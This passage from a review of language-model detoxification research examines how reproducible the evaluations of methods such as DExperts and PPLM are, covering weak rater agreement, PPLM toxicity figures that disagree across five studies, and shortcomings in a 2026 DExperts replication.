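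The low agreement between raters is more worrying. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, averaged 0.13. When seven of the raters judged their pairs again about a month later, their alpha with their own earlier answers was only 0.46. When Dinkar and colleagues had 20 people instead of three judge 120 of the pairs, the results of all four comparisons changed, and the one with DAPT reversed. They suspect the task was ambiguous, because the instructions defined fluency as both grammar and coherence without explaining coherence. A more detailed definition did not clearly help.

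The paper reports coefficients of variation, which measure how far each share moved, of 26.0 for GPT-2 and 46.9 for DAPT, but only 0.09 for PPLM and 0.08 for GeDi. The formula that produces the first two values gives about 24 for PPLM and 22 for GeDi. The small numbers appear to be standard deviations printed in the wrong place, and they make the repeat look more successful than it was.

This low agreement weakens the original finding that people consider DExperts and GPT-2 equally fluent, because raters who agree so little could easily miss a moderate difference. It doesn't show that DExperts is less fluent. The same doubt applies to Quark's small leads in fluency, which come from the same three questions and also from three raters per pair. Lu and colleagues report agreement only for a separate experiment on repetitive text, where alpha for fluency was 0.35.

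### PPLM in five studies

Rerunning an automatic evaluation ought to be simpler, but Lorandi and Belz (2024), in *Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques*, found that it doesn't always give the original numbers and can reveal errors in the original work. They studied other methods of controlling text. Among detoxification methods, PPLM has the most contradictory record:

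| Study | Model | Toxicity probability without PPLM | With PPLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gehman and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Welbl and colleagues | Transformer-XL, 1.4 billion parameters | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-2 Large | 0.520 | 0.518 |
| Yang, Yi and colleagues | GPT-2 Large | 0.714 | 0.709 |
| Faal and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | 0.234 | 0.337 |

Gehman and colleagues drew fewer continuations from PPLM, but this explains only part of the difference. Liu and colleagues' smaller sample does not explain their result either. They ran PPLM on 1,000 prompts, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.49 to 0.55, so their version cannot have had an effect as large as the one Gehman and colleagues found.

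PPLM's results vary between papers in ways that model size doesn't explain. It worked well on GPT-2 Small in one study but made the same model more toxic in another, and it also worked on a model larger than GPT-2 Large. The most likely explanation is tuning, since PPLM is so slow that few researchers have time to try many settings. Welbl and colleagues, who got a good result, had PPLM's lead author, Sumanth Dathathri, on their team. A weak PPLM result in a paper by other researchers is therefore poor evidence of what the method can do, and the same may be true of other methods that appear only as baselines.

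### A replication of DExperts

Surana, Rathod and Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, replicated DExperts on GPT-2 Small with the expert and anti-expert that Liu and colleagues had released. They generated one continuation per prompt and scored it with Perspective. Toxic continuations made up 4.2% of the output from plain GPT-2 and 0.0% with DExperts, which they describe as a safety rate of 100%.

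This result agrees in direction with the original study, but its size is hard to judge because Surana and colleagues don't say how many prompts they used. Even if none of 1,000 continuations is toxic, the true rate could be as high as 0.3%. In the original study, the version with small experts had a toxicity probability of 0.118, so at least 0.5% of its continuations were toxic by the 2021 scores.

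The replication also provides no evidence on the trade-off between toxicity and quality. One of its research questions was whether DExperts lowers toxicity without harming quality, and the paper states that quality remained acceptable, but it reports neither perplexity nor diversity. The settings suggest some damage to quality. Surana and colleagues lowered $\alpha$ from 2.0 to 1.5 to make the text more natural and added a penalty for repeated words because the output was repetitive. They list no such penalty for plain GPT-2, so the comparison changes both the method and the penalty.

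Their timings also differ from the original ones. A continuation took 2.0 seconds with DExperts and 0.2 seconds without it, a tenfold slowdown, while Liu and colleagues measured a twofold slowdown for GPT-2 Large with small experts. Running three models of the same size should take about three times as long as running one, so much of the delay probably comes from the implementation.

Surana and colleagues then tested DExperts on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about social groups, and 1.5% of the continuations were toxic. They interpret this as a weakness against subtle hate speech, which may be right, since the anti-expert learned from openly abusive comments. But they did not run plain GPT-2 on the same prompts, so the 1.5% could be a large reduction or no reduction at all.

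One paper raised the length limit from 20 tokens to 30 for its ToxiGen test, which by itself would increase generation time from 2.0 seconds to about 3.0. Generation took 3.2 seconds, and the paper suggests that DExperts needs more computation for difficult prompts, but DExperts does the same calculation for every token, whatever the text.
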